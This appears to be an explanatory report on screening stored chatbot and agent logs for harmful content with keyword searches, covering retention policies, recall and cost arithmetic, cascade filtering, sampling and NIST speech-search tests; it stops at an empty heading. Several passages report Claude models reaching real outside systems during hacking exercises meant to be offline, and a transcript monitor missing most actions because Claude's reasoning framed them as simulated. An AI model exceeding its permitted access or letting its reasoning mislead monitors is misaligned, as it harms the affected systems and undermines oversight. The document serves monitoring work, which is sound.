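# Keyword spotting for finding harmful content in the stored logs of AI systems

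## What keyword spotting is and what the logs of AI systems contain

Keyword spotting means finding where chosen words occur in recorded speech, or in images of pages, without first turning the whole recording or page into text. Its most familiar use is in voice assistants, which listen for a wake-up word. Engineers also use it to index audio and route phone calls.

Companies that run chatbots and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by operating software tools on their own) store records of what people typed or said and what the systems did in response. A small part of this material is harmful, such as requests for help with a cyberattack, but there are far too many records for anyone to read them all. Searching for telltale words is the obvious easy way to choose which ones to read. But people misspell and reword things, sometimes on purpose, so a word search can miss the harmful material.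 Nobody appears to have published a trial of keyword spotting for speech or page images on AI logs, so most of the evidence on how much such a search misses comes from other kinds of archive.

### Finding words without transcribing everything

*Deep Spoken Keyword Spotting* (López-Espejo, Tan and colleagues, 2021) treats spotting as a subproblem of automatic speech recognition. A spotter only has to decide whether a given stretch of sound is one of the listed terms (the words or phrases on the search list), while full transcription has to identify every word in the recording. The spotter usually computes a score and reports a hit when the score passes a set level, called the threshold. This takes much less computation than transcription, so a phone or a pair of earphones can do it all day.

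Keyword spotting and full speech recognition overlap. One of the earliest approaches to keyword spotting runs a full large-vocabulary recogniser, then looks for the keyword among the many word sequences that the recogniser scored as likely. The searcher can choose new keywords after the recogniser has run, but the method requires heavy computation. López-Espejo and colleagues consider that computation prohibitive for small devices but not for some other uses, such as offline audio search. Searching an archive of stored conversations is offline audio search, so the usual reason for preferring a light spotter, that it must run on a small chip with a small battery, matters less there.

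Work on keyword spotting dates back to at least April 1973, when Bridle presented *An Efficient Elastic-Template Method for Detecting Given Words in Running Speech* to the British Acoustical Society. Two utterances of the same word differ in timing, with some parts longer and others shorter, so the method stretches a stored pattern of the word to fit. A Bell Labs paper, *On the Use of Dynamic Time Warping for Word Spotting* (1981), lists Bridle, and Christiansen and Rushforth, as earlier workers on the problem. Some accounts wrongly date the first work to the late 1980s, around when a statistical design appeared with one model for the keyword and another for everything else. The first spotter built on a deep neural network followed in 2014.

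Researchers on document images later borrowed keyword spotting from speech research. *A survey of document image word spotting techniques*, by Giotis, Sfikas and colleagues, explains that they did so because optical character recognition, the standard way of turning a page image into text, works well on modern print in known fonts but badly on handwriting, stained paper or faded ink. A word spotter compares the appearance of the query with that of the words on the page, without converting the page to text, and returns a ranked list of the closest matches. Uses include sorting handwritten mail that contains words such as "urgent" and searching the forms that ambulance crews fill in.

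In both fields the searcher can either type the wanted word or supply a sample of it, which is a few recordings of someone saying the word or a picture of the word cut from a page. Given a sample, the system looks for whatever resembles it. López-Espejo and colleagues point out that adding a word to an ordinary neural spotter may require retraining it, while a sample-based system can add a new word from a few recordings. Typed queries are probably more useful for screening logs, since a safety team's list exists as text and may be long. A sample could still help with spoken slang that has no settled spelling.

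### What a deployment log holds

A deployment log is the stored record of a deployed AI system's use. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, a guide written largely by staff of the UK AI Security Institute, use "log" for any record that comes from using such a system. Their list covers these things:

- what goes into the model: user messages, prompts and instructions
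- what comes out of it: replies, written reasoning and tool calls, which are the model's requests to run a piece of software
- what the surroundings send back, such as terminal output or the contents of a web page
- metadata: timestamps, error codes, and counts of tokens (the word fragments in which models process text)

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, surveyed 90 studies of agent logs and found that the logs can also include messages between agents and records of what an agent had permission to do. They call these logs semi-structured. Fields such as the model's name, or which step started another, have a fixed form, but the questions, retrieved documents and model messages are mostly free text.

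This mixture of message types affects keyword searches because a word's meaning depends on where it appears. When an agent fetches a news report about a bombing, the word "bomb" enters the log even though the user didn't ask about bombs. Software can separate the message types before searching, as Dubois and colleagues recommend. Searching only user messages avoids that false alarm, but misses anything harmful that an agent did without being asked.

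A log's contents also depend on who holds the copy. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* help page, the compliance logs for business customers of this now discontinued browsing agent included the conversation but not the agent's individual actions or its chain of thought. A customer searching those logs could not have found a harmful action that the conversation didn't mention.

### Which audio and images companies keep

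Companies keep text the longest. ChatGPT conversations stay in the account until the user or a workspace's policy deletes them, and OpenAI then removes them permanently within 30 days, according to its *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. Google keeps Gemini chats for 18 months by default, 72 hours if the user has turned off activity saving, and up to three years if human reviewers have read them, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026). According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company deletes a conversation from its systems within 30 days of the user deleting it, unless its automated safety systems have flagged the chat. It keeps flagged chats for up to two years and their safety scores for up to seven.

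How long audio is kept varies even within one company. OpenAI stores sound clips from ChatGPT's current voice mode, Live, beside a transcript and keeps them for 30 days, according to its *ChatGPT Voice* help page as of November 2026. In Standard, an older mode that OpenAI is retiring on December 11, 2026, the audio is deleted once it has been transcribed, unless the user has agreed to share audio for training. OpenAI's *Voice Dictation* page says that audio from dictated messages is kept for as long as the chat remains in the user's history. For meetings that business users record, OpenAI's *Enterprise compliance information for ChatGPT record mode* says that the audio is deleted immediately after transcription.

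Google stores audio, video and shared screens from Gemini's live mode with the rest of the user's activity, so the 18-month default applies to them too. Judging by its public pages, Anthropic keeps less. Its *What personal data is collected when using dictation* says that dictation audio is deleted after it is converted to text. For full spoken conversations, its *Use voice mode* says that text transcripts are saved but doesn't say how long the audio is kept. DuckDuckGo's *Is Duck.ai voice chat and dictation private?* says that no audio is stored after a chat ends.

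Developers who use these models through a programming interface have separate rules. OpenAI's *Your data* page says that the company keeps logs for detecting abuse for up to 30 days by default, including those from its real-time speech service and image generator. It keeps no data from its transcription service. Approved customers can have their content left out of the logs, but OpenAI still keeps, for manual review, any uploaded image that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material. From June 2026, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* requires prompts and outputs from its most capable models to be kept for 30 days on every platform, even for customers who had arranged for no retention.

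Screenshots enter the logs mainly through agents that operate a browser or a desktop. OpenAI kept screenshots from its discontinued agent until the user deleted the chat, and removal could then take up to 90 days. The July 2026 version of OpenAI's help page for the agent's successor, *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, gave no retention period for screenshots. Anthropic's *Using Claude in Chrome safely* says that when Claude works in a browser, whatever is visible in its tabs "becomes part of the conversation".

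These retention periods limit what a late search can cover. If a safety team learns in December of a slang term that has been in use since spring, it can search for the term in that spring's typed chats, except those that users have deleted. The ChatGPT voice clips from those months are gone, leaving only the transcripts.

### The expensive step is reading

Most items in these logs are therefore already text. This is an inference from the lists of contents, because the companies' pages don't give a breakdown by type. Text may not take up most of the disk space, since one screenshot can use more than many pages of chat.

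In speech and page images, keyword spotting avoids the work of transcription. A typed log is already text, so string search, which looks for an exact sequence of characters or a pattern of them, can run on it directly with very little computation. Most of the work comes afterwards, when a person or a capable model has to read the messages and judge them. Dubois and colleagues call reading everything impractical for large collections. A keyword list reduces that reading by serving as a first search of the whole archive, which selects the items that get a closer look.

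Keyword spotting in its original sense applies only to the audio and images, and much of the work of extracting text from these is already done. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all store transcripts of spoken conversations. When a Gemini user attaches a picture, Google's software reads the text in it while preparing the answer. Where such text is stored, string search can use it, and a speech spotter is worth running only if it catches words missing from the transcript. It could well do so. OpenAI warns that its voice transcripts "are not verbatim records" and may differ from what people said when voices overlap or there is background noise. The remaining candidates for spotting are recordings with poor transcripts or none, and screenshots and scans whose text nobody has extracted.

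A keyword search is also rarely the only cheap filter available. OpenAI's abuse logs can contain the outputs of classifiers, trained models that score a message or conversation for harm, and the safety scores that Anthropic keeps for seven years are similar. A word list is useful only if it finds something those scores miss or costs less than producing them.

### Two kinds of miss

A search by listed terms can fail on a harmful message in two ways, and the remedies differ.

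In the first kind of miss, a listed term is present but the search fails to detect it, for example because the speaker mumbled, the ink had faded, or the user typed a zero for the letter o. López-Espejo and colleagues note that a speech system that cuts the sound into separate segments may split a keyword across two of them, so that neither half scores high enough to count. A better detector or a lower threshold helps with such misses.

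In the second, the message is harmful but contains no listed term in any form, so a better detector would not help. Dubois and colleagues found a similar problem while checking why AI agents had done unexpectedly badly on a set of hacking exercises. Some of the logs suggested that the agents were declining to carry out certain steps, so the team searched the agents' messages for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few cases, but further reading showed that the wording of refusals varied, including between model generations, and that some clear refusals had none of the obvious words. Refusals are not harmful content, and the guide gives no count of how many the search missed, so the example does not show how often keyword spotting misses harmful messages. Some harm is visible only across many messages. Anthropic gives this as the reason for its 30-day rule, because certain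 attacks involve many requests, such as sending hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one works.

A small invented example shows how to count both. Take 10,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 48 | 198 | 246 |
| Not flagged | 52 | 9,702 | 9,754 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all items that are harmful, here 1%. Recall is the share of harmful items that the search flags, here 48 of 100, or 48%. The other 52 are false negatives. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, here 48 of 246, or about 20%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the search flags, here 198 of 9,900, or 2%. Precision and the false positive rate are easy to confuse, but in this example the false positive rate is low even though about four-fifths of the flagged messages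 are harmless.

Now suppose that 60 of the 100 harmful messages contain a listed term in some form and that the search detects it in 48 of them. The term coverage is 60%, and the detection rate is 48 of 60, or 80%. Their product is the recall, 48%, as long as no harmful message is flagged by accident. Of the 52 false negatives, 12 contain a listed term that the search missed, and 40 contain no listed term. Lowering the threshold might catch some of the 12, but it would also produce more false alarms. Finding the other 40 would require a longer list or another method.

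The operator of a real archive would not have this table. Reading the flagged messages would show that 48 are harmful and 198 are not. To estimate the number of harmful messages the search missed, which is 52 here, someone would have to read a sample of the unflagged messages, and on these counts only about one in 190 of those is harmful.

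## The arithmetic of screening rare content with a cheap first search

The invented example had one harmful message in every hundred, but harm is usually much rarer in real archives. The example also left out the closer reading of flagged items, which misses some harmful ones. Suppose instead that an archive holds 100 million conversations, of which 10,000, or one in 10,000, are harmful. Suppose that 60% of the harmful conversations contain a listed term, that the search detects the term in 85% of those, and that it also flags 1% of the harmless conversations. The closer reader then recognises 90% of the harmful conversations it receives. All of these rates are assumptions.

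### How the losses multiply

Of the 10,000 harmful conversations, 6,000 contain a listed term. The search flags 5,100 of them and the reader confirms 4,590. Overall recall is therefore

term coverage × detection rate × reader's recall = 0.6 × 0.85 × 0.9 = 0.459

This holds even if the stages don't fail independently, as long as each rate describes only the conversations that reached that stage. The 90% has to be the reader's recall on flagged conversations, which could differ from its recall on the whole archive because conversations that contain an obvious word may well be the easiest to recognise.

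The system misses 5,410 harmful conversations. Of these, 4,000 contain no listed term, 900 contain one that the search failed to detect, and 510 reached the reader but were judged harmless. A better reader can recover only the 510, because the other 4,900 never reach it. A perfect reader would raise the number of harmful conversations found to 5,100. Perfect detection of listed terms with the original reader would raise it to 5,400, and increasing term coverage from 60% to 80% with the original search and reader would raise it to 6,120. On these figures, the list is the best part to improve, although a longer list also brings more false alarms.

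Anthropic missed an incident in this way in the summer of 2026. Its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during hacking exercises that were supposed to have no internet access. The company found three such incidents by scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic reported in September that the scan had relied on an AI agent's search, which missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. A fourth incident was in that set, so closer reading of the original 141,000 could not have found it. Staff came across the missing set while assembling transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator.

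Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, which Anthropic already knew about, and nothing else as bad. This is close to the design in the example, but the transcripts came largely from internal testing and training. Term coverage was also probably much higher than 60%, because people don't paraphrase an IP address as they might the name of a drug. Finding all four incidents is weak evidence of high recall, since a search that catches half of all incidents would still catch all four one time in 16.

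### When two stages save money

In the example, the search wrongly flags 1% of the 99.99 million harmless conversations, or about a million. The reader receives 1,005,000 conversations in all, and one in 197 of them is harmful. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares the problem to testing for a disease that one person in 10,000 has, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

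Suppose that searching a conversation costs a thousandth as much as reading it closely. Searching the whole archive then costs as much as 100,000 close readings, and reading the flagged conversations adds 1,005,000 more. The total is about 1.1% of the cost of reading everything. Reading everything would find 9,000 harmful conversations, since the reader overlooks one in ten, and the two stages find 51% of those. Spending the two-stage budget on close readings of randomly chosen conversations would find about 100.

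More generally, let *s* be the cost of searching one conversation as a fraction of the cost of reading it, and *f* the share of conversations that the search flags. The two stages cost *s* + *f* of what full reading costs, so they are cheaper whenever *s* + *f* is below 1. Almost any word list passes that test. It is harder to get more finds for the same money than random reading would, which requires

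*s* + *f* < term coverage × detection rate

In the example, the left side is 0.011 and the right side is 0.51. A list full of common words could fail, because if it flagged half of all conversations and about half of the harmful ones, it would do no better than chance.

The search adds little to the total cost. If it were free, the total would fall only from 1.1% to 1.0% of the cost of reading every conversation. Most of the money goes on reading harmless conversations that contain a listed word, so a false positive rate of 5% instead of 1% would raise the total to 5.1%.

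Flagged conversations are also likely to be long, because a longer conversation gives a word search more chances to raise a false alarm. If each harmless message has a 0.1% chance of raising one, a ten-message conversation has about a 1% chance and a 200-message conversation about 18%. *CascadeFilter* (2026), a paper on two-stage filtering of documents, notes that cost grows with the length of the documents as well as their number, so the saving depends on which ones move to the expensive stage. If the flagged conversations in the example were three times as long as average, the total cost would still be only 3.1% of the cost of reading everything, but that is nearly three times the first estimate.

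Database researchers call this arrangement a cascade. In the usual version, according to *Fast LLM-Based Semantic Filtering* (2026), a cheap model scores every document and a large language model reads only those with inconclusive scores. The system accepts the highest-scoring documents and rejects the lowest-scoring ones unread. A word list can't safely be used to accept documents this way when only one in 197 of the conversations it flags is harmful, so every hit has to be read.

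*Analytical Queries for Unstructured Data* (2025) cites speedups of 10 to 3,000 times over running the expensive model on everything, and the example's factor of about 90 falls within that range. Most of the methods behind those speedups, however, guarantee neither recall nor precision. Recall figures from this field can also mislead, because the reference answers often come from the expensive model. In *Cascadeability and the Realization Gap* (2026), a document counts as a match if the expensive model labels it as one. Recall measured this way leaves out that model's own mistakes, so in the example it would be 51%, although the system finds only 46% of the harmful content.

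Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used a cascade to search real chatbot conversations for exchanges in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, and for related warning signs such as a user in crisis. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened 1,499,397 conversations and passed 110,233 of them, or 7.4%, to the larger Claude Opus 4.5. To measure what Haiku missed, they ran both models on a separate set of 5,000 conversations. Haiku dropped 78.4% of that set, but only 12% of the conversations that Opus rated moderate or severe on any measure.

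That is a first-stage recall of about 88%, which may not hold for ordinary traffic. The 5,000 conversations came from users who had submitted feedback, and Haiku passed 21.6% of them, about three times the share in the main sample. Haiku also reads each conversation, so it can recognise harmful ones that contain no listed word, but it costs more per conversation than a string search.

Some companies can now afford to skip the first search. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's bioweapon filters did not run on conversations between its models and outside contractors, and the setting that disabled them also disabled the record of what they would have flagged. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company later had Claude Sonnet 5 read every human turn in about 133 million exchanges. Sonnet rated 1,197 transcripts high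 risk, but Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the others were red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour. A company prepared to do this would save money by running a word search first, but it would miss some content that a full reading would catch.

### Repeated mentions

The 85% detection rate in the example applies to whole conversations. A conversation that mentions a listed term several times gives the search several chances to notice it. If the search detects each mention with probability *d*, and its misses are independent of one another, the chance that it detects at least one of *k* mentions is

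1 − (1 − *d*)^*k*

The expression in brackets is the chance of missing one mention, and raising it to the power *k* gives the chance of missing all *k* mentions. If *d* is 0.6, the search catches 84% of conversations with two mentions, 94% of those with three and 99% of those with five. By the same reasoning, a mediocre speech spotter could do well on long recordings.

Misses are often not independent, though. Someone who types a zero for the letter o to get past a filter probably does it every time, and a speaker's accent doesn't change between one mention and the next. If the search catches every mention in 60% of conversations and none in the other 40%, its average rate per mention is still 0.6, but it catches only 60% of conversations however often the word comes up. Real searches presumably fall between this case and full independence, so the formula gives an optimistic figure. It also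 doesn't help with conversations that contain no listed term, for which *k* is zero.

A monitor that reads transcripts more closely can also miss many harmful actions for the same reason. Anthropic tested one of its models for checking stored transcripts on the most serious of the four hacking incidents. It flagged only around 1% of Claude's actions, because Claude's written reasoning kept describing the surroundings as a simulation and the monitor treated that description as true. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions, the flag rate rose to about 50%. The reasoning had hidden most of the evidence throughout the run, so giving the same monitor more of the transcript would not have fixed the problem.

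### Rates that companies have published

One in 10,000 is a realistic rate for some kinds of content. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.05% contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. It also estimated that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The user figures are higher partly because a person is counted after one such conversation, even if all their other messages are ordinary.

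Sharma and colleagues give a rate per conversation, which fits the example better. Opus rated 0.076% of the 1.5 million Claude conversations as having severe "reality distortion potential". This label covers cases such as the assistant confirming a delusional belief or supplying invented information. They calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these.

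With 76,000 harmful conversations and every other assumption unchanged, the word search flags 38,760 of them and the reader confirms 34,884. False alarms stay at just under a million, so the total work is still about 1.1% of what full reading would take. One flagged conversation in 27 is harmful, up from one in 197. The table repeats the calculation for other published rates, treating each as a rate per conversation. Its last column gives the total work per confirmed find, measured in close readings.

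| Rate used | Harmful per 100 million | Harmful among flagged | Confirmed | Close readings per find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.076%, severe reality distortion potential (Sharma and colleagues) | 76,000 | 1 in 27 | 34,884 | 33 |
| 0.05%, suicidal thoughts or intent (OpenAI) | 50,000 | 1 in 40 | 22,950 | 49 |
| 0.01%, psychosis or mania (OpenAI) | 10,000 | 1 in 197 | 4,590 | 241 |
| 0.0009%, high-risk biology in contractor chats (Constantin) | 900 | 1 in 2,180 | 413 | 2,660 |

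Recall is 46% in every row because it doesn't depend on prevalence. Each find costs about eighty times as much in the bottom row as in the top row.

The bottom row is rough because it divides a count of transcripts by a count of exchanges, and most of those transcripts came from people deliberately testing the model. Term coverage of 60% also probably would not apply to all four kinds of content. In the conversations that Sharma and colleagues describe, users ask things like "am I crazy?" and the assistant answers "CONFIRMED", but both also appear in many harmless chats. Nobody has published the term coverage of a word list for this kind of content.

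Other companies' rates are harder to find. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) uses ChatGPT's figures as a stand-in for every chatbot, and notes that Google had released no comparable figure for Gemini as of May 2026. Counts of what a company caught don't provide those rates. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* lists 15,079 child-safety reports to NCMEC, the US clearing house for such reports, in the first half of 2026. Of these, 12,614 came from matching files against digital fingerprints of known abuse images. The page doesn't give the number of files the company checked, or the amount of new material the fingerprints and classifiers missed.

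### Estimating what the search missed

After the search in the main example, about 99 million conversations remain unflagged, 4,900 of them harmful. Suppose the operator, who doesn't know how many are harmful, reads *n* unflagged conversations at random and finds no harm. If a fraction *q* of the unflagged conversations are harmful, the chance of finding none is (1 − *q*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *q* is about 3/*n*. The operator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate of harm is below 3/*n*.

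To show that fewer than 1,000 harmful conversations remain among 99 million, the operator has to show that the rate is below one in 99,000. That takes a random sample of about 300,000 conversations with no harmful ones in it. In the example, 4,900 harmful conversations remain, so a sample of that size would contain about 15. Scaling up from 15 gives an estimate of roughly 5,000 missed conversations, with a 95% range from about 2,800 to 8,200. The operator would learn that the first search caught between 38% and 65% of the harmful conversations, and the sample would add more than a quarter to the cost of the whole exercise.

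Much smaller samples are common in eDiscovery, the work of searching a company's files for documents relevant to a lawsuit. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" in that field on samples of 2,399 documents, enough to estimate the share of relevant documents among the unreviewed ones to within two percentage points. In the example, two percent of 99 million conversations is nearly two million, about 200 times the total number of harmful ones. A sample of 2,399 would contain no harmful conversations about 89% of the time, and the operator could then conclude only that no more than about 124,000 remained. Webber (2012) warns in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* that such small samples can give a misleading impression of perfect recall.

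*The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) criticises another habit in legal work, that of checking recall for the later review but leaving out the keyword search that came before it. The paper argues that recall must cover the whole collection and the overall effort. In the example, an operator who made this mistake would report 90% recall when the true figure is 46%.

The model that reads the sample must also be very accurate. If it wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand, 300,000 draws produce about 300 false alarms and 15 real cases. Counting every flag would inflate the estimate about twenty-fold, so people would have to check each flagged conversation. Missed cases matter less. If the model overlooks one harmful conversation in ten, the operator needs about 333,000 clean draws instead of 300,000.

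### Matching the search to the aim

A safety team that wants examples, perhaps to see how a new scam works, can accept low recall. In the main example, it gets 4,590 of them for about 1% of the cost of reading every log. But they all contain words the team already thought of, so a classifier trained on them alone might learn little more than the keyword list.

A team that wants to know how common the harm is should not count hits. Dividing 4,590 confirmed finds by 100 million conversations gives 0.0046%, less than half the true rate. Trends in these counts can mislead even more. If users moved to new slang and term coverage fell from 60% to 40%, confirmed finds would drop by a third even if the amount of harm stayed the same.

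A plain random sample avoids this bias, but estimating a rate of one in 10,000 to within 20% either way takes about 960,000 careful readings, nearly as much work as the entire two-stage search. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Manickavasagam, 2026) describes a method that needs fewer readings and has run daily on a content platform for over a year. It uses a model's scores to make riskier and more widely viewed items more likely to enter the sample, then corrects for the uneven odds by weighting each item. An item with a one-in-100 chance of selection, for instance, counts as 100 items. Keyword hits could help set the odds in the same way, as long as conversations without a hit keep some chance of selection. How much reading the method saves depends on how well the scores pick out harm. Harmful items that the model scores as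 harmless remain as hard to sample as before.

Catching nearly everything is the hardest aim for a word list. To confirm 80% of the harmful conversations with a reader whose recall is 90%, the first search would have to flag 89% of them. A first search with a detection rate of 85% would fall short even if every harmful conversation contained a listed term. Kang, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Selection with Guarantees using Proxies*, developed algorithms that use a limited number of expensive judgments to meet a chosen recall target with high probability. The algorithms rely on graded scores from a cheap model, such as an image classifier, so the operator can lower the threshold until enough of the rare items are above it. A plain word list gives every conversation with no hits the same score of zero. That group includes the 4,000 harmful conversations without a listed term and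 nearly all the harmless ones, so the only threshold low enough to include those 4,000 flags the whole archive.

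## Tests on archives of recorded speech

The last example assumed a detection rate of 85%. In tests on recorded speech, measured rates range from more than 80% on English telephone calls to less than 25% on some Spanish television programmes. None of these recordings are conversations with AI systems. A voice chat, in which one person talks close to a phone, is probably more like the telephone calls than the harder recordings from conference halls.

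Intelligence agencies have long been interested in searching recorded speech for keywords. In 2015 The Intercept published documents, leaked by Edward Snowden, that describe US National Security Agency (NSA) software for indexing recorded phone calls so that analysts could search them. Most published accuracy figures come from other sources, especially the evaluations that NIST, the US standards institute, has held since 2006.

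### Four ways to search audio

The statistical design of the late 1980s compares the keyword's model with a "filler" model of everything else. Tejedor, Fapšo and colleagues (2012), in a comparison of ways to search speech with a spoken sample, describe a version that first cuts the audio into short overlapping frames, one starting every hundredth of a second. A neural network estimates how well each frame fits each phone, a single speech sound such as the "k" in "cat". The keyword model is the chain of phones in the keyword's pronunciation, while the filler model allows any phones in any order. The spotter fits both models to the same stretch of sound and computes

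likelihood of the sound under the keyword model ÷ likelihood of the sound under the filler model

The filler model can match any word, including the keyword. The ratio of the keyword model's likelihood to the filler model's is therefore close to 1 when someone said the keyword, and lower when they said something else. Noise worsens the fit of both models, so much of its effect cancels out in the ratio. The spotter adjusts the ratio for the word's length and reports a hit wherever the resulting score passes the threshold. It needs no vocabulary beyond the keyword list, but searching for a new term requires another pass over the archive.

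A lattice search runs a full recogniser and stores its competing guesses, with their probabilities, in a network called a lattice. A transcript keeps only the best guess, so it may have "rice in" where the speaker said "ricin", but the lattice may still contain "ricin" with a probability of, say, 0.2. *Rapid and Accurate Spoken Term Detection* (Miller, Kleber and colleagues, 2007) describes how the company BBN built an index from such lattices. For each word in a lattice, the software calculates the share of the total likelihood that belongs to paths containing that word, then adds up the shares of copies of the same word that overlap in time. It stores the results in one sorted list per word and discards the lattices. To search for a word, the software then only has to look up its list. For a phrase, it looks for the words in the right order without long gaps, and gives the phrase the lowest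 of their probabilities.

Dynamic time warping, the successor to Bridle's stretched patterns, searches with a recorded sample of the word and needs no spelling. Let *D*(*i*, *j*) be the difference between frame *i* of the sample and frame *j* of the archive. In their 2012 comparison, Tejedor and colleagues compute it from the two frames' phone probabilities, as the negative logarithm of their cosine similarity. Let *C*(*i*, *j*) be the lowest total difference when the first *i* frames of the sample are matched to a stretch of the archive that ends at frame *j*. Then

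*C*(*i*, *j*) = *D*(*i*, *j*) + min{ *C*(*i* − 1, *j*), *C*(*i*, *j* − 1), *C*(*i* − 1, *j* − 1) }

The three options allow the archive speaker to be faster than the sample at that point, slower, or equally fast. Setting *C*(1, *j*) = *D*(1, *j*) lets a match begin anywhere in the archive. A low total at the last frame of the sample marks a likely match. The system divides each total by the length of its path, counting a diagonal step as √2 and any other step as 1, so that long words don't score worse just because they are long. This takes a lot of computation. A half-second sample has 50 frames and an hour of audio has 360,000, so searching one hour for one word takes 18 million frame comparisons.

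Newer neural systems match a typed query directly to the sound. Yusuf, Černocký and Saraçlar (2023), in *End-to-end Open Vocabulary Keyword Search with Multilingual Neural Representations*, train two networks together. One turns the archive into a series of vectors (lists of numbers), one for every 40 milliseconds, which the system stores. The other turns the letters of the query into a single vector **e**. For each stored vector **h**, the system computes

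probability that someone is saying the query at that moment = σ(**h** · **e**)

where the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A run of moments above the threshold counts as a hit. The large network processes the archive only once, so a new term costs one small calculation and a pass over the stored vectors.

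Of these methods, only the lattice search runs a word recogniser over the whole archive, and it has been the most accurate in most tests. It needs the same computation as full transcription, so keyword spotting saves much less work than its name suggests. The other methods skip the word recogniser but still pass every second of audio through a neural network.

A long keyword list can make spotting slower than transcription. Barreiros, Monteiro and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Open-Vocabulary Keyword Spotting*, ran a spotter with a list of 16,062 medical terms before a speech recogniser, to identify rare words the recogniser was likely to encounter. On recordings of Portuguese medical consultations, transcription took 0.07 seconds of computing per second of audio without the spotter and 0.76 seconds with it.

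### How NIST scores a search

NIST's measure is the term-weighted value. Miller and colleagues give the formula, which for a single term is

*N*correct ÷ *N*true − 999.9 × *N*false ÷ (*T* − *N*true)

*N*true is the number of times people said the term, *N*correct is the number of those that the system found, *N*false is the number of false alarms, and *T* is the length of the archive in seconds. A system's score is the average over all terms. A perfect system scores 1, a system that reports nothing scores 0, and one with many false alarms can score far below 0.

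Suppose that people say a term 20 times in 10 hours of audio, and that the system finds 15 of these and raises 2 false alarms. Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, so the score is

15 ÷ 20 − 999.9 × 2 ÷ (36,000 − 20) = 0.75 − 0.056 ≈ 0.69

False alarms can only lower the score, so the average detection rate is at least as high as the score. A system that scores 0.69 found an average of at least 69% of each term's occurrences.

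These scores measure how well a system finds occurrences of a word, not harmful conversations. A system is credited for finding "bomb" even when a newsreader says it. A perfect score would show only that the detection rate, one factor in recall, is high. Term coverage, another factor, could still be low.

The average also leaves out every term that nobody said, because the formula would otherwise divide by zero. In most batches of recordings, a safety team's list would consist largely of such terms, and false alarms on them would not affect the score.

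The formula also rewards a system for guessing at rare words. A term spoken only once counts as much in the average as one spoken a hundred times, so finding that one occurrence raises the score a lot. By Miller and colleagues' calculation of the best threshold, a system searching three hours of audio should report a candidate for a word spoken once if it has at least an 8% chance of being right, compared with about 65% for a word spoken 20 times.

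### The 2006 NIST evaluation

NIST's first evaluation covered English, Arabic and Mandarin. Each system had to index the recordings before its builders saw the search terms. Each set of recordings had about 1,000 terms, from "yeah" and "Baghdad" to "relief pitcher Mariano Rivera". A hit counted as correct if it was within half a second of the true position.

BBN had the highest scores on telephone calls in all three languages. On English it scored 0.833 out of a maximum of 1. Its index took up about 1 MB per hour of audio, and searches took less than a hundredth of a second per term. Most of the computation went into building the index, which took 43 hours of processor time per hour of audio.

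In *A Phonetic Search Approach to the 2006 NIST Spoken Term Detection Evaluation*, Wallace, Vogt and Sridharan (2007) tried to avoid that drawback by recognising phones instead of words. Their system stored short phone sequences and looked for ones close to the pronunciation of the search term.

| System | Recordings | Score | Processing hours per hour of audio | Index per hour of audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
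| Miller and colleagues (BBN) | English calls | 0.833 | 43 | 1.0 MB |
| Miller and colleagues, faster version | English calls | 0.761 | 2.7 | 0.5 MB |
| Miller and colleagues | Mandarin calls | 0.381 | 15 | 0.8 MB |
| Miller and colleagues | Levantine Arabic calls | 0.347 | 9.5 | 1.4 MB |
| Wallace and colleagues | English news | 0.227 | 18 | 558 MB |
| Wallace and colleagues | English calls | 0.087 | 18 | 558 MB |

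The phone-based system skipped the word recogniser, but it still took longer to build its index than BBN's faster version and was far less accurate. Wallace and colleagues had not optimised their indexing for speed, so a better-engineered phone search might have built its index faster, but the gap in accuracy would remain.

BBN scored lower in Mandarin and Arabic, where its speech recognition was also worse. The company had 2,300 hours of telephone speech to train its English recogniser but only 57 for Levantine Arabic. Inconsistent spelling in the reference transcripts also lowered the scores, because NIST required an exact match.

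BBN's tests on practice recordings help in judging the voice transcripts that AI companies keep. When BBN searched only the recogniser's best guess, as anyone searching a stored transcript does, it scored 0.754 on English. Searching the lattices, which also contain the recogniser's other guesses, raised the score to 0.852. In Levantine Arabic, the score rose from 0.242 to 0.410. A company that deletes audio as soon as it has a transcript can't later use this method to find words that the recogniser got wrong.

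Lattices miss words too. Miller and colleagues calculated their system's score with no penalty for false alarms, which is the share of search-term occurrences that were anywhere in the index. It was 96% for English, 67% for Levantine Arabic and 55% for Mandarin, and no choice of threshold could have recovered the rest.

### Languages with little training data

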